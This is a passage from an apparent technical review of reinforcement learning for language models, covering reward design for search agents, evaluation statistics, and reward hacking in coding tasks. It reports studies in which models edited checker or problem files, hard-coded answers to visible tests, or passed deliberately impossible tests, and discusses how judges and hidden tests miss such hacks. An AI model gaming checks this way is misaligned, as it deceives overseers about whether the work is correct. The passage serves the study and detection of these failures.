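*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch. Verma was not an author, and the team, based mainly at Leiden University, used different training software. The results are therefore separate evidence, although both projects trained Qwen models and built on Search-R1.

The Leiden team trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions each require two to four linked facts. They compared three rewards, with three seeds each. The first reward was one point for an exact match and nothing otherwise, and the second was the F1 score. The third was also the F1 score, except that completely wrong answers in a valid format received 0.1. The table shows the seed with the longest runs.

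| Reward | Highest average reward | Highest exact match in training | Best held-out exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with 0.1 for format | 0.358 | 20.5% | 30.9% |
| F1 only | 0.314 | 21.9% | 35.2% |
| Exact match only | 0.216 | 21.6% | 31.8% |

The reward function that produced the highest average reward had the lowest exact match, but the exact match scores in training are too close to support a ranking. Each step sampled 320 completions, so even a ten-step average would have a standard error of at least 0.7 points. A clearer result is that the highest reward was 66% above the lowest while exact match in training was nearly equal. This gap was present in the first ten steps, when all three runs had an exact match between 4.5% and 4.8% but rewards of 0.113, 0.072 and 0.045.

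The rewards rank differently by held-out accuracy across all three seeds. At the best checkpoints up to step 180, accuracy averaged 30.7% with the format reward, 30.5% with F1 alone and 27.1% with exact match alone. Exact match alone came last at every seed. If the rewards made no difference, a reward named in advance would come last all three times with probability $1/27$, or 3.7%. Jayadas and colleagues chose each checkpoint using the same questions they used to report its score, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

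### Logging the parts separately

Plotting each term's contribution would expose the problem in the format example. The format contribution rises from 0.040 to 0.095, while the correctness contribution falls from 0.270 to 0.252. An operator should plot these weighted values alongside the raw scores, because a large change in a raw score may hardly affect the total.

Verma recommends recording every completion with its reward terms, F1, exact match, searches and final answer. The record should also include whether the length limit cut the completion off and which version of the reward code scored it. The version matters because the training software gave the reward function only the completion's text and the reference answer. The function had to extract the searches and passages from the text, so a change to the extraction code could move the reward curve even if the policy did not change.

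The records can also distinguish between kinds of failure. On the multi-step tests, Jayadas and colleagues found that 22.8% of completions from the exact-match agents ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% for F1 alone and 5.0% with the format reward. Among completions that made two searches and finished, the exact-match agents had the highest accuracy of the three, at 38.6%. Their main weakness was therefore failing to finish, which neither average reward nor average accuracy would show.

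### Paying for behaviour only when the answer is right

Verma's remedy was to multiply the behavioural terms by a *gate*, a number that is zero when the answer is wrong and grows as it improves. If $B$ is the weighted sum of grounding and the three penalties, the new reward is

$$R=F_1+F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B,\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The gate $F_1\sigma(F_1)$ is 0 for an F1 of 0, 0.052 for 0.1, 0.311 for 0.5 and 0.731 for 1. In the *Jaws* example, stopping with the wrong answer now gets a reward of 0. A second search that succeeds gets $1+0.731\times0.2=1.146$, so the expected reward for trying is $1.146q$. This is positive for any chance of success $q$ above 0, so the agent no longer has an incentive to stop early.

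In the format example, a gate that gives the format point only to correct answers would make the average fall slightly with accuracy, from 0.282 to 0.279. This assumes that format and correctness are independent.

The smooth gate is useful because it gives partly correct answers intermediate scores, so the policy has something to learn from before it can answer perfectly. Multiplying by F1 alone would do much the same, since $\sigma(F_1)$ only varies between 0.5 and 0.73. Verma argues that the gate has to be smooth to keep the reward differentiable, but a policy gradient uses only the reward's value, not its derivative.

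Gating has two drawbacks. If the policy almost never gets any part of an answer right, the gate is nearly always closed and the policy learns nothing from the behavioural terms. In such cases, Verma recommends supervised training, partial credit or easier questions first. The gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so a policy that fails after ten repeated searches gets zero, the same as one that fails after a single search. In a later chapter on web tasks, Verma proposes applying the penalties for invalid actions and loops to every attempt, and gating only extras such as efficiency.

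*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) shows that ungated penalties can help. Xu, Lu and colleagues trained 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models to search, using F1 as the reward. The policies stopped giving final answers, because no answer and a wrong answer both scored zero. Their accuracy on the questions they did answer stayed fairly stable. The team then subtracted 0.1 from the reward if a completion had no search and another 0.1 if it had no answer.

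| Reward | Average exact match, 3B | Average exact match, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 28.8% | 39.1% |
| Exact match | 29.7% | 42.2% |
| F1 with the two penalties | 32.1% | 42.9% |

Verma's gate would have disabled the no-answer penalty, because a completion without an answer has an F1 of zero. The penalties also gave the policy little to exploit. Once it searched and answered every time, both were zero, and only a better answer could raise the reward. But a wrong answer can earn the full grounding reward on every question. So whether to gate a term depends on whether the policy can keep collecting points from it without answering correctly.

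Training on F1 alone doesn't always cause a collapse. It did in Xu and colleagues' runs, and Verma reports that an agent trained this way began searching excessively and collapsed by about step 600. But Jayadas and colleagues' F1-only agents kept answering, and nobody has established why the results differ.

### What the repaired agent achieved

Verma's final version combined the gate with Clip-Cov, a change to the optimiser that blocks updates on the tokens where the policy is narrowing its choices fastest. Entropy stayed in a moderate range, and the policy kept improving for longer than in earlier versions. The book compares the 4-billion-parameter agent with Search-R1 on six question sets.

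| Test | 4B agent (%) | Search-R1 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 61.1 | 58.7 |
| HotpotQA | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.0 | 27.3 |
| Natural Questions | 33.3 | 40.6 |
| PopQA | 18.5 | 43.5 |
| MuSiQue | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Average | 28.2 | 33.9 |

The agent was ahead on two tests and 5.7 points behind on average, but even the two leads are doubtful. Verma describes the evaluation behind the comparison with published agents as small, and 61.1% corresponds to 22 correct answers out of 36. On a test of that size, one question changes the score by 2.8 points, so the 2.4-point lead on TriviaQA is less than one answer. The TriviaQA and Natural Questions scores also appear earlier in the book, before the gate is introduced, as the results of a run with a rewritten description of the search tool, so the table may not measure the effect of the gate.

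Verma attributes the large PopQA deficit to a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia that lacks many obscure facts. But Xu and colleagues also used a 2018 Wikipedia and the same type of retriever, and their 3-billion-parameter reproduction of Search-R1 scored 38.1% on PopQA. The Leiden agents, which also searched a 2018 Wikipedia, scored between 31.9% and 38.3% with a much smaller model. Something else must explain most of the gap, and a small sample of questions may be part of the reason.

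The experiments that remove one feature at a time also leave the gate's contribution unclear. Verma reports that a run without the gate did not collapse but performed worse, while a run with the gate but without Clip-Cov was unstable. The book gives no scores or seed counts for these results. If a run can avoid collapse without the gate, the collapse at step 1,302 probably had another cause as well. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, the one without the cost penalty stopped at about step 250, and the one without the redundancy penalty had not started.

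One of the agent's largest gains came from raising the turn limit to four, not from a new reward. The change added about 15 points on questions that need several searches, because the lower limit had been cutting the policy off before it could finish.

### How many questions a test needs

Verma initially chose checkpoints using about 36 questions from each test set. The best checkpoint, from step 750 of the final version, scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions. On 500 questions from each set, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%.

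For a test of $n$ questions and an accuracy of $p$, the 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the score by

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 50%, this half-width is 16.3 points for 36 questions and 4.4 points for 500. Both drops are well within the uncertainty of the smaller test, and picking the best checkpoint had probably inflated the scores on that test.

Verma considers 500 questions enough to tell apart two checkpoints that differ by 5 points. That is optimistic if the checkpoints answer different questions, because the half-width for the difference is then $4.4\sqrt2=6.2$ points. Giving both checkpoints the same questions helps, since only the questions on which one succeeds and the other fails affect the comparison. If that happens on 20% of questions, the half-width is about

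$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20}{500}}=0.039$$

or 3.9 points, which is just small enough.

Using more test questions doesn't correct for differences in procedure between evaluations. Two evaluations of the same final checkpoint, each with 500 questions per test set, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Even if each average came from only 500 questions in total, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, so the 7.7-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Verma says the gap could come from differences in the question files, the search tool's description, the extraction of answers, the saved model or the search index, but doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

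Jayadas and colleagues raised their untrained model's exact match 6.6-fold just by replacing a long prompt with a minimal one. An operator comparing checkpoints therefore has to keep the prompt and the answer-extraction code fixed.

The disagreement between the two evaluations affects the book's main case. Before its accuracy fell, the flawed run had an exact match of 26.8%, between the repaired agent's two averages, so it is unclear whether the repaired agent was better than the earlier checkpoint. The gap between the evaluations is also larger than the 6.9-point fall that Verma attributes to reward hacking, so the fall is good evidence only if both measurements used the same procedure.

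The book's table of that run doesn't give the number of questions. If the two scores came from about 36 questions on each of the six test sets, the fall would be about 1.7 standard errors, treating the measurements as independent. That is suggestive but could be chance. The explanation of how a weighted sum can hide a loss of accuracy follows from the arithmetic, so it holds either way.

### How many training runs a comparison needs

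Testing one checkpoint more thoroughly doesn't show what would happen if the operator trained the policy again with another seed. To compare two training methods, Verma uses a standard formula for the number of seeds per method:

$$n\approx\frac{2(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference the operator wants to detect, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores across seeds. Setting $z_\alpha=1.96$ and $z_\beta=0.84$ gives a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Verma puts $\sigma$ at about 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

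| Difference to detect | Seeds per method |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 44 |
| 2 points | 98 |

(The last row in the book shows 99, which comes from using more decimal places and rounding up.) Detecting a 2-point difference would take 196 training runs in total. With three seeds per method, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect is about 11 points.

The number of seeds needed depends heavily on $\sigma$. In the Leiden experiment, the standard deviation across three seeds was between 1.5 and 2.7 points, depending on the reward. With a $\sigma$ of 2 points, three seeds are enough to detect a 5-point difference, and 16 are enough to detect a 2-point one. The eight random-reward runs on OLMo-2, however, had a standard deviation of around 30 points. An operator therefore needs to estimate $\sigma$ from repeated runs of the same system.

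Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, made such an estimate while training models to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. That is close to Verma's figure, although these runs were supervised and used no policy gradient. Three runs give only a rough estimate. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is about 2 to 28 points. Two similar scores and one much lower one also suggest occasional failures more than ordinary scatter.

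The same trained model can score differently from run to run because language models usually sample their answers at random. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine mathematics models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to generate answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest variation on tests of 30 and 40 questions.

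The upper figure is probably the gap between extreme runs. If a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation of its score cannot exceed 9.1 points. In the paper's results on the 2024 AIME, models scoring above 25% have standard deviations between 3.1 and 8.9 points. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of another training method, reports that scores can differ by 15 points between two answer-generation seeds. It adds that a 3-point gain from one attempt at such a test is usually noise.

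Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs on small tests. Ten runs reduce a standard deviation of 6 points to a standard error of about 1.9. They retested several models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, all starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The starting model averaged 28.7% on the 2024 AIME. Three versions called Open-RS averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, but none of these improvements was statistically significant. Only DeepScaleR, at 37.0%, showed robust gains across the tests.

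Policy-gradient training did produce clear gains from other starting models. One Qwen2.5-Math-7B model rose from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on the 2025 AIME. The study supports Verma's warning about small tests with evidence from another group and another task. However, it measures variation between repeated evaluations of one checkpoint, so it cannot confirm the 5-point figure for variation between training runs.

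### Whether the reward lags behind the policy

Verma also claims that the reward and loss curves lag the policy's real ability by about 50 to 100 steps. An operator who sees a flat curve should therefore wait at least that long before stopping a run. The figure comes from Verma's own experiments, and the book advises readers to measure the lag in their own systems before using this figure as a rule.

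The average reward has no built-in delay, because each point scores completions from the policy at that step. A delay can come from how the operator reads the curve. A trailing average over 100 to 200 steps moves every change back by about 50 to 100 steps, for example. Noise can have the same effect without any smoothing. Suppose the true average reward rises by 0.001 per step and each point has a standard error of 0.061, as in the earlier example of a 256-completion batch. The operator compares the mean of the latest $k$ steps with the mean of the $k$ before them. The expected difference is $0.001k$, and it reaches twice its standard error when

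$$0.001k=2\times0.061\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

This gives a $k$ of 31, so the operator needs about 62 steps to see an improvement that began immediately.

The book includes a short program for measuring the lag, but it can't establish that a lag exists. It shifts the training reward against held-out accuracy by 0 to 150 steps and reports the shift with the highest correlation. Two curves that both rise in a straight line have a correlation of 1 at every shift, so the upward trend of a successful run can make the result meaningless. The program also tries shifts in only one direction, so it can't detect held-out accuracy trailing the reward. A better test would remove the trend, allow shifts both ways and check whether the result holds across several runs.

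Waiting is reasonable when the curve is too noisy to show slow progress. It won't help if most groups have identical rewards and so supply no gradient. In the search run, waiting would have done harm, because exact match had already fallen by about a quarter by step 1,000 while the reward still showed no sign of a problem.

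## Code trained against visible tests

Comparing a reward curve with correctness is unusually easy when the task is writing code. Programming problems usually come with tests, which pair inputs with the outputs a correct program should give. An operator can compute the reward from some of these tests, the *visible* ones, and keep the others *hidden*. Running both sets on the same completions gives two curves for one training run. Both curves rise if the policy is learning to program, but the gap between them widens if it is learning only to pass the visible tests.

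Suppose the visible tests for a squaring function check only the inputs 2 and 3. A program that returns 4 for 2, 9 for 3 and 0 for everything else earns the full reward but fails a hidden test on the input 5.

### An arithmetic task with two scores

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a very small task for this comparison. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and must reach the target with ordinary arithmetic, using each number exactly once. With 3, 5 and 10 and a target of 35, 3 × 10 + 5 works. One file states the numbers and the target and leaves a blank for the expression, and a second file contains the function that checks it. The model returns both files, so it can also alter the problem or the check to make a wrong answer pass.

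The proxy reward is 1 if the returned check accepts the returned expression, and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers, regardless of how the model changed the files. A completion is a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. The experimenters trained the model on the proxy reward and a basic format reward, and recorded the true reward without training on it.

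The gap between the two average rewards is

$$\bar R_{\text{proxy}}-\bar R_{\text{true}}=P(\text{passes, wrong})-P(\text{fails, correct})$$

The last term covers correct expressions in files that no longer run. If 90% of completions pass, 60% are correct, and 5% are correct but fail, the gap between the pass rate and the correct rate is 30 points, but 35% of completions are hacks. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a later project that reuses the task, measures hacking by the gap alone, which can slightly understate the rate.

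### When the two curves part

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters directly on the task. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the check, and their true reward levelled off when hacking began. The other six got better at the arithmetic, although they had access to the same loophole.

The team then fine-tuned the six resistant models on worked solutions and repeated the training. In this second round, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B almost never hacked at first, but they started within about 100 steps and peaked at 80% to 90%. Their true reward fell as their proxy reward rose, so an operator who saw only the proxy curve would have thought the run was excellent. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most probable token, so at most 3.7% of its answers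 could have been correct.

A rare hack can spread this fast because it works on every problem, whereas a correct expression works for only one set of numbers. Each step sampled 32 problems with eight completions each, so if 1% of completions are hacks, 92% of steps contain at least one. On a problem that the policy otherwise fails, GRPO reinforces a lone hack as strongly as it would a lone correct answer.

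*Right in the Right Way* reports the same pattern in its own runs. When trained on the proxy reward alone, the policy quickly stopped doing the arithmetic and changed the check instead.

### Where the hacking came from

The worked solutions came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 of its attempts and kept those with a proxy reward of 1. Filtering by reward is common, but it keeps every successful hack. Of the 15,599 solutions left, 187 (about 1.2%) were hacks.

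The strongest evidence that these few examples mattered comes from removing them. When the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the remaining solutions and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78, higher than with any other remedy they tried. The form of the hacks also suggests that the examples mattered. The 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with the examples almost always altered the check, while the 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to hack without any examples always altered the problem.

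Contaminated examples did not affect every model this way. The hacking rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked. Khalifa and colleagues therefore tested higher contamination levels on three small models, using 2,000 solutions of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. More contamination generally meant earlier hacking. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% at all three levels, while Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with 5% contamination and at roughly 45% to 52% with 10% or 20%.

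The researchers conclude that a higher proportion of hacks in the training data makes the model hack more. But they fixed the total at 2,000 solutions, so raising the proportion also raised the number of hacks, from 100 to 200 to 400. Comparing their two experiments is more informative. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after training on 187 hacks among 15,599 solutions, and about 80% of the time after training on 100 among 2,000. Fewer hacks had a larger effect, which supports their conclusion, although the second dataset also contained far fewer honest solutions.

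When the team could not rely on clean data, a penalty for hacking also worked. Applying it required only comparing the returned files with the originals, because every hack in this task changes a file. Hacking fell below 20% and the true reward kept improving, even though a hack still earned 0.25 to 0.75 points, depending on the penalty, which was more than an ordinary wrong answer. Instructions not to tamper with the files suppressed hacking faster, but the stricter version of these instructions reduced the true reward to zero.

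### Whether the behaviour spreads

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the behaviour carried over by giving three trained models problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The models saw up to three tests per problem. A language model then flagged programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned constants chosen to satisfy them. The table shows flagged programs as a share of those that passed the visible tests.

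| Model | Before any training | After training on the arithmetic task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

The third model, Qwen3-8B, went from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder LeetCode problems, the three trained models reached only 10% to 14%.

A decline in programming ability can't explain much of the increase here, although it would raise a rate calculated this way by reducing the number of honest passes. If the number of hacks had stayed constant, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's honest passes would have had to fall by 94% to move the rate from 4% to 41%. The monitor's errors are a greater concern. It agreed with human annotators on 75% to 97% of programs, depending on the model and test set, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

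The trained models had learned to alter files in the arithmetic task, but on HumanEval they instead wrote answers for the particular tests they could see. Khalifa and colleagues interpret this as a general disposition to exploit the reward. However, the HumanEval prompt used nearly the same wording and file format as the training prompt, so the experiment does not show how the models would behave in a different kind of coding tool.

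### A run in which score and accuracy rose together

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained policies on code without running any tests during training. The reward came from a reward model that scores how likely a program is to be correct. They had trained it on pairs of programs, one that passed all its tests and one that failed at least one. To check for reward hacking, they extended a run of Qwen3-8B-Base from 250 to 650 steps and evaluated it every 50 steps. The reward model's score and *pass@1*, the share of problems solved in one attempt, both rose steadily, which they say confirms that there was no reward hacking.

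That conclusion depends on the definition of hacking. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites a formal definition under which hacking occurs when optimising the proxy reduces true performance. By that definition, the run shows no hacking up to step 650. But a policy can also exploit the reward while improving at the task, so two rising curves don't rule out exploitation.

Other figures from Zhu and colleagues suggest that some of the rise had little to do with correctness. In records from training Qwen3-8B-Base on the same problems, correct programs had an average score of 10.94 and incorrect ones 3.77. But the starting model's correct and incorrect programs together averaged 1.73, so incorrect programs must have scored higher later in training than at the start. Some of that increase may have a harmless cause, such as tidier code.

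More worryingly, a policy could have gained some reward just by writing more, as in summarisation. When the highest-scoring program in a group was wrong, its code was on average 28% longer than that of correct top-scoring programs, and the whole response was 38% longer.

Given one correct and one incorrect program, the reward model scored the correct one higher 87.9% of the time. The test programs came from the same model and problem set as its training data, so it could be less accurate on programs from a policy 650 steps into training. The run also kept a KL penalty, and a decline might begin only after more optimisation, as with over-optimised summaries.

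The agreement between the curves is due more to this reward model than to code in general. Zhu and colleagues trained the same policy with two other reward models on a larger set of problems. With one, responses grew explosively and the score itself dropped, and with the other, performance declined throughout training.

### What hidden tests miss

A program can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones without cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) examined how often such programs do cheat. They gave 154 difficult contest problems to three finished coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent could read and edit the visible tests, but the researchers withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. People then reviewed suspicious programs.

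Of the 462 programs, 14 passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were hacks, and three were heuristics that worked for only part of the problem. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. On the 145 problems with sound tests, nine programs passed every visible test but failed a hidden one, and only two of them were hacks. An operator who attributes the whole gap between visible and hidden results to hacking would therefore overestimate the amount of hacking.

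The hidden tests also let some bad programs through. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every test without solving the problem in general. If a program is wrong on a share $f$ of inputs, the chance that $k$ randomly chosen tests all miss the error is

$$(1-f)^k$$

A program that fails on 5% of inputs has a 60% chance of passing ten randomly chosen tests. Tests are rarely a random sample, which can make a faulty program even more likely to pass. In a flower-arranging problem that Zhu and colleagues examined, the input could be as large as 30, but the automatically generated tests stopped at 9. A program that tries every arrangement follows about 33,000 branches for an input of 9 and about $10^{17}$ for an input of 30, so it passes all the tests but would take far too long on the larger input. Splitting those tests into visible and hidden halves would not help, because neither half would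 include an input above 9.

Tests can also reject correct code. Gabor and colleagues found nine problems whose tests accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On these, Codex hard-coded answers to particular tests four times out of nine, compared with 0.7% of the time on the sound problems. In a training run, such a problem would reward only programs fitted to the tests, so it would teach the policy to hack.

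Suppose 60% of a policy's programs are correct, and the hidden tests reject 6% of correct programs and accept 10% of wrong ones. Measured accuracy is

$$0.60\times0.94+0.40\times0.10=0.604$$

The two errors nearly cancel. If the policy drifts towards wrong programs that pass the tests, so that the tests accept 30% of wrong programs, measured accuracy rises to 68.4% even though true accuracy has not improved.

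Because of these limits, Gabor and colleagues added a judge, a separate language model that reads the problem and the final program. On the sound problems, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks. But people reviewed only 27 programs, and the team assumed that nearly all the unflagged ones were legitimate, so a hack that every method missed would not count as a miss. The judge also caught hacks that a comparison of test results could not detect because they had failed even the visible tests.

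### Problems that no correct program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered tests so that they contradicted the written specification, for example by changing an expected output from 2 to 3. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. A program that follows the specification must fail the altered tests, so they could count any pass as a violation without judging each program.

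The researchers made two versions of each task. One changes a single expected value in the tests, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The tasks came from 103 contest problems and 349 repairs to real software projects. For the repairs, the researchers removed altered tests that the original solution or an empty change could still pass. They had no standard solutions for the contest problems and did not check the altered tests for them.

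When one test value was altered, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible repairs but only 2.9% of the impossible contest problems. When the tests contradicted each other, it passed 54% of the repairs. These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On contest problems with contradictory tests, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but made no significant difference to its performance on the original problems. A low rate under one prompt may therefore not describe the model in general.

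Gabor and colleagues object that many violations consist of correcting a wrong test, which a user might want. Zhong and colleagues' results also show that a pass isn't always an exploit. When they hid the tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero, and most of the remaining passes seem to have come from programs written to accommodate unexpected requirements.

The impossible tasks can also test judges, because every passing program is known in advance to be a violation. Two Claude models detected 86% to 89% of the violations on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the repairs. GPT-5 judged well in *EvilGenie*, but it was judging contest problems, so it may not do as well on larger projects.

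Both benchmarks tested finished models, but an operator could run a fixed set of impossible tasks, kept out of training, on every checkpoint. The pass rate should always be zero, so the operator can interpret a rise without comparing it with a second curve. With 103 tasks, a result of zero is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

### Predicting when hacking will start

Hidden tests and impossible tasks reveal hacking only after it has begun. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict its onset, the first training step at which at least half the sampled completions are hacks. The hacking rate before training did not reliably predict onset. Some models that hacked more at the start reached it later, and the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of completions per problem all changed the timing.

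For each training problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws completions from these probabilities and adjusts the probabilities using rules fitted to records of real runs. Draws on one problem can also change the probabilities for others. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onsets for an untried set of training choices.

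In the main test, the team fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then predicted the onset for eight training set-ups of the 4-billion-parameter version and compared the predictions with ten real runs of each. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and its rank correlation with the real medians was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of the same set-up did worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onsets vary so much between seeds that five runs give a poor estimate of the median. Eight set-ups is a small sample for judging a correlation.

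Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose the order of training problems, and report that the chosen orders allowed 96.6% more training before the onset of hacking. The method needs earlier runs in the same environment and with the same pool of problems, and a detector that can label the hacks in those runs. It cannot warn of an exploit that the detector does not recognise. The alarm also comes late, because onset is defined as the point when half the completions are hacks, and accuracy can then be no higher than 50%.

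## Automated research in which the average rose and the best result did not

When a policy writes code for users, every wrong program does them a disservice, so it makes sense to raise the average test result. In research, a team can try hundreds of ideas and keep only the best one. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, trained a language model to propose ideas for machine-learning experiments. The average result improved, but the best result in each round did not.

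### Ideas scored by running them

The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. It received the code of a small experiment, reasoned about it and described one change in plain language. Another language model wrote the code for that change, a cluster of processors ran it, and the measured result was the reward. Ideas whose code failed scored zero.

Si and colleagues set two tasks. In the mathematics task, the experiment was itself a GRPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the reward was the highest validation accuracy the model reached in a fixed time. In the pretraining task, the experiment trained a 124-million-parameter language model for 25 minutes, and the reward was 1 divided by its validation loss. In each epoch, they sampled 256 ideas for the mathematics task and 128 for pretraining, all from a single prompt.

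| Task | Average reward at start | Average reward at end | Epochs | Reward of the unchanged experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.253 | 0.343 | 40 | 0.480 |
| Pretraining | 0.194 | 0.246 | 68 | 0.307 |

In both tasks the highest reward per epoch fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

### How much of the rise came from code that ran

Both averages ended below the score of the unchanged experiment, largely because ideas that fail to run count as zero. The average reward is the share of ideas that run multiplied by the average score of those that do. If every idea that ran had matched the unchanged experiment, the whole pretraining curve could be explained by the share that ran rising from 63% to 80%, and the mathematics curve by a rise from 53% to 71%. The true shares were probably somewhat different, since some ideas run but make the experiment worse.

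Si and colleagues also describe the pretraining result as a fall in average validation loss from 5.150 to 4.066. Apart from rounding, these figures are the reciprocals of the average rewards, so they include failed ideas, which have no loss. If 80% of ideas ran with a loss of 3.255 and the rest failed, this calculation would give an average loss of 4.07, although no experiment had a loss near that.

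Most of the 0.052 rise in the pretraining average must have come from fewer failures or fewer harmful changes rather than better ideas. The lowest loss found in the whole project was 3.141, equivalent to a reward of 0.318, which is only 0.011 above the unchanged experiment. The maximum therefore had little room to rise in this task, so its flat curve is weaker evidence than the one for mathematics.

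Si and colleagues also tried *evolutionary search* on the mathematics task. This method leaves the model's weights unchanged. It shows the model earlier ideas with their results and asks for variants of the successful ones and for new ideas. Within ten rounds, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course that set the same task. Better ideas therefore existed, and the system could run them. This result doesn't show that search beats policy-gradient training, because the search used Claude and GPT-5 models, while the policy-gradient training used Qwen.

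### Why the policy settled on two ideas

Si and colleagues attribute the flat maximum to a loss of variety in the ideas. At the start of the pretraining run, 51 of the 128 ideas were either to swap one standard normalisation layer for another or to average the weights of several checkpoints. By epoch 68 the count was 119. Both changes were easy to code and reliably earned some reward.

The policy's thinking before each idea also became much shorter, while the ideas stayed about the same length. In the first 20 epochs, the 30% of ideas with the longest thinking ran successfully less often than the 30% with the shortest. The team hypothesizes that longer thinking goes with more complex ideas, which fail more often when turned into code, so the policy gets more reward by thinking less.

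Suppose a safe change always runs and scores 0.48, while ambitious changes run only half the time and score 0.70 when they do. The ambitious changes average 0.35, so training on the average favours the safe one. Yet a team that tries ten ambitious changes has a 99.9% chance of scoring 0.70 at least once.

The loss of variety also reduces the chance of finding something unusual. Ideas other than the two favourites fell from 77 per epoch to 9. If 1% of those other ideas were breakthroughs, the chance of seeing at least one in an epoch would fall from 54% to 9%.

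Three attempted fixes showed no clear gain in their early epochs, so the team stopped them. Adding results from earlier ideas to the prompt made no significant difference. A length bonus kept the thinking from getting shorter, but the total reward did not rise. A penalty for ideas that resembled the previous epoch's kept similarity steady, and the reward rose about as it had without the penalty.

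Luck inflates the highest reward in an epoch, just as it inflates the score of the best of several checkpoints. This happens even when the policy has lost its variety, because running the same change 119 times gives 119 chances of a lucky result. A team therefore has to rerun the top-scoring idea with new seeds before believing its score.

### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

For problems with right and wrong answers, the equivalent of the best result is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent,

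$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

The score for a test set is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

A model that solves each problem with probability 0.3 on every attempt has a pass@1 of 0.30 and a pass@8 of $1-0.7^8=0.94$. Another model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 0.50 on both measures. The second model has the higher average reward, but a user who can easily check several answers, for example by running tests, would do better with the first.

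Evaluators usually draw $n$ samples per problem, count the $c$ correct ones and estimate pass@k as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The pass@$k$ estimate is the share of all possible selections of $k$ samples that contain at least one correct answer. With one correct answer in 16 samples, the estimate of pass@8 is 0.50, because half the selections of eight include that answer. Putting $p=1/16$ into the earlier formula would give 0.40, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

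### What policy-gradient training does to pass@k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and held out 821 others. The table shows percentages.

| Step | Pass@1, training | Pass@256, training | Pass@1, held-out | Pass@256, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
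| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
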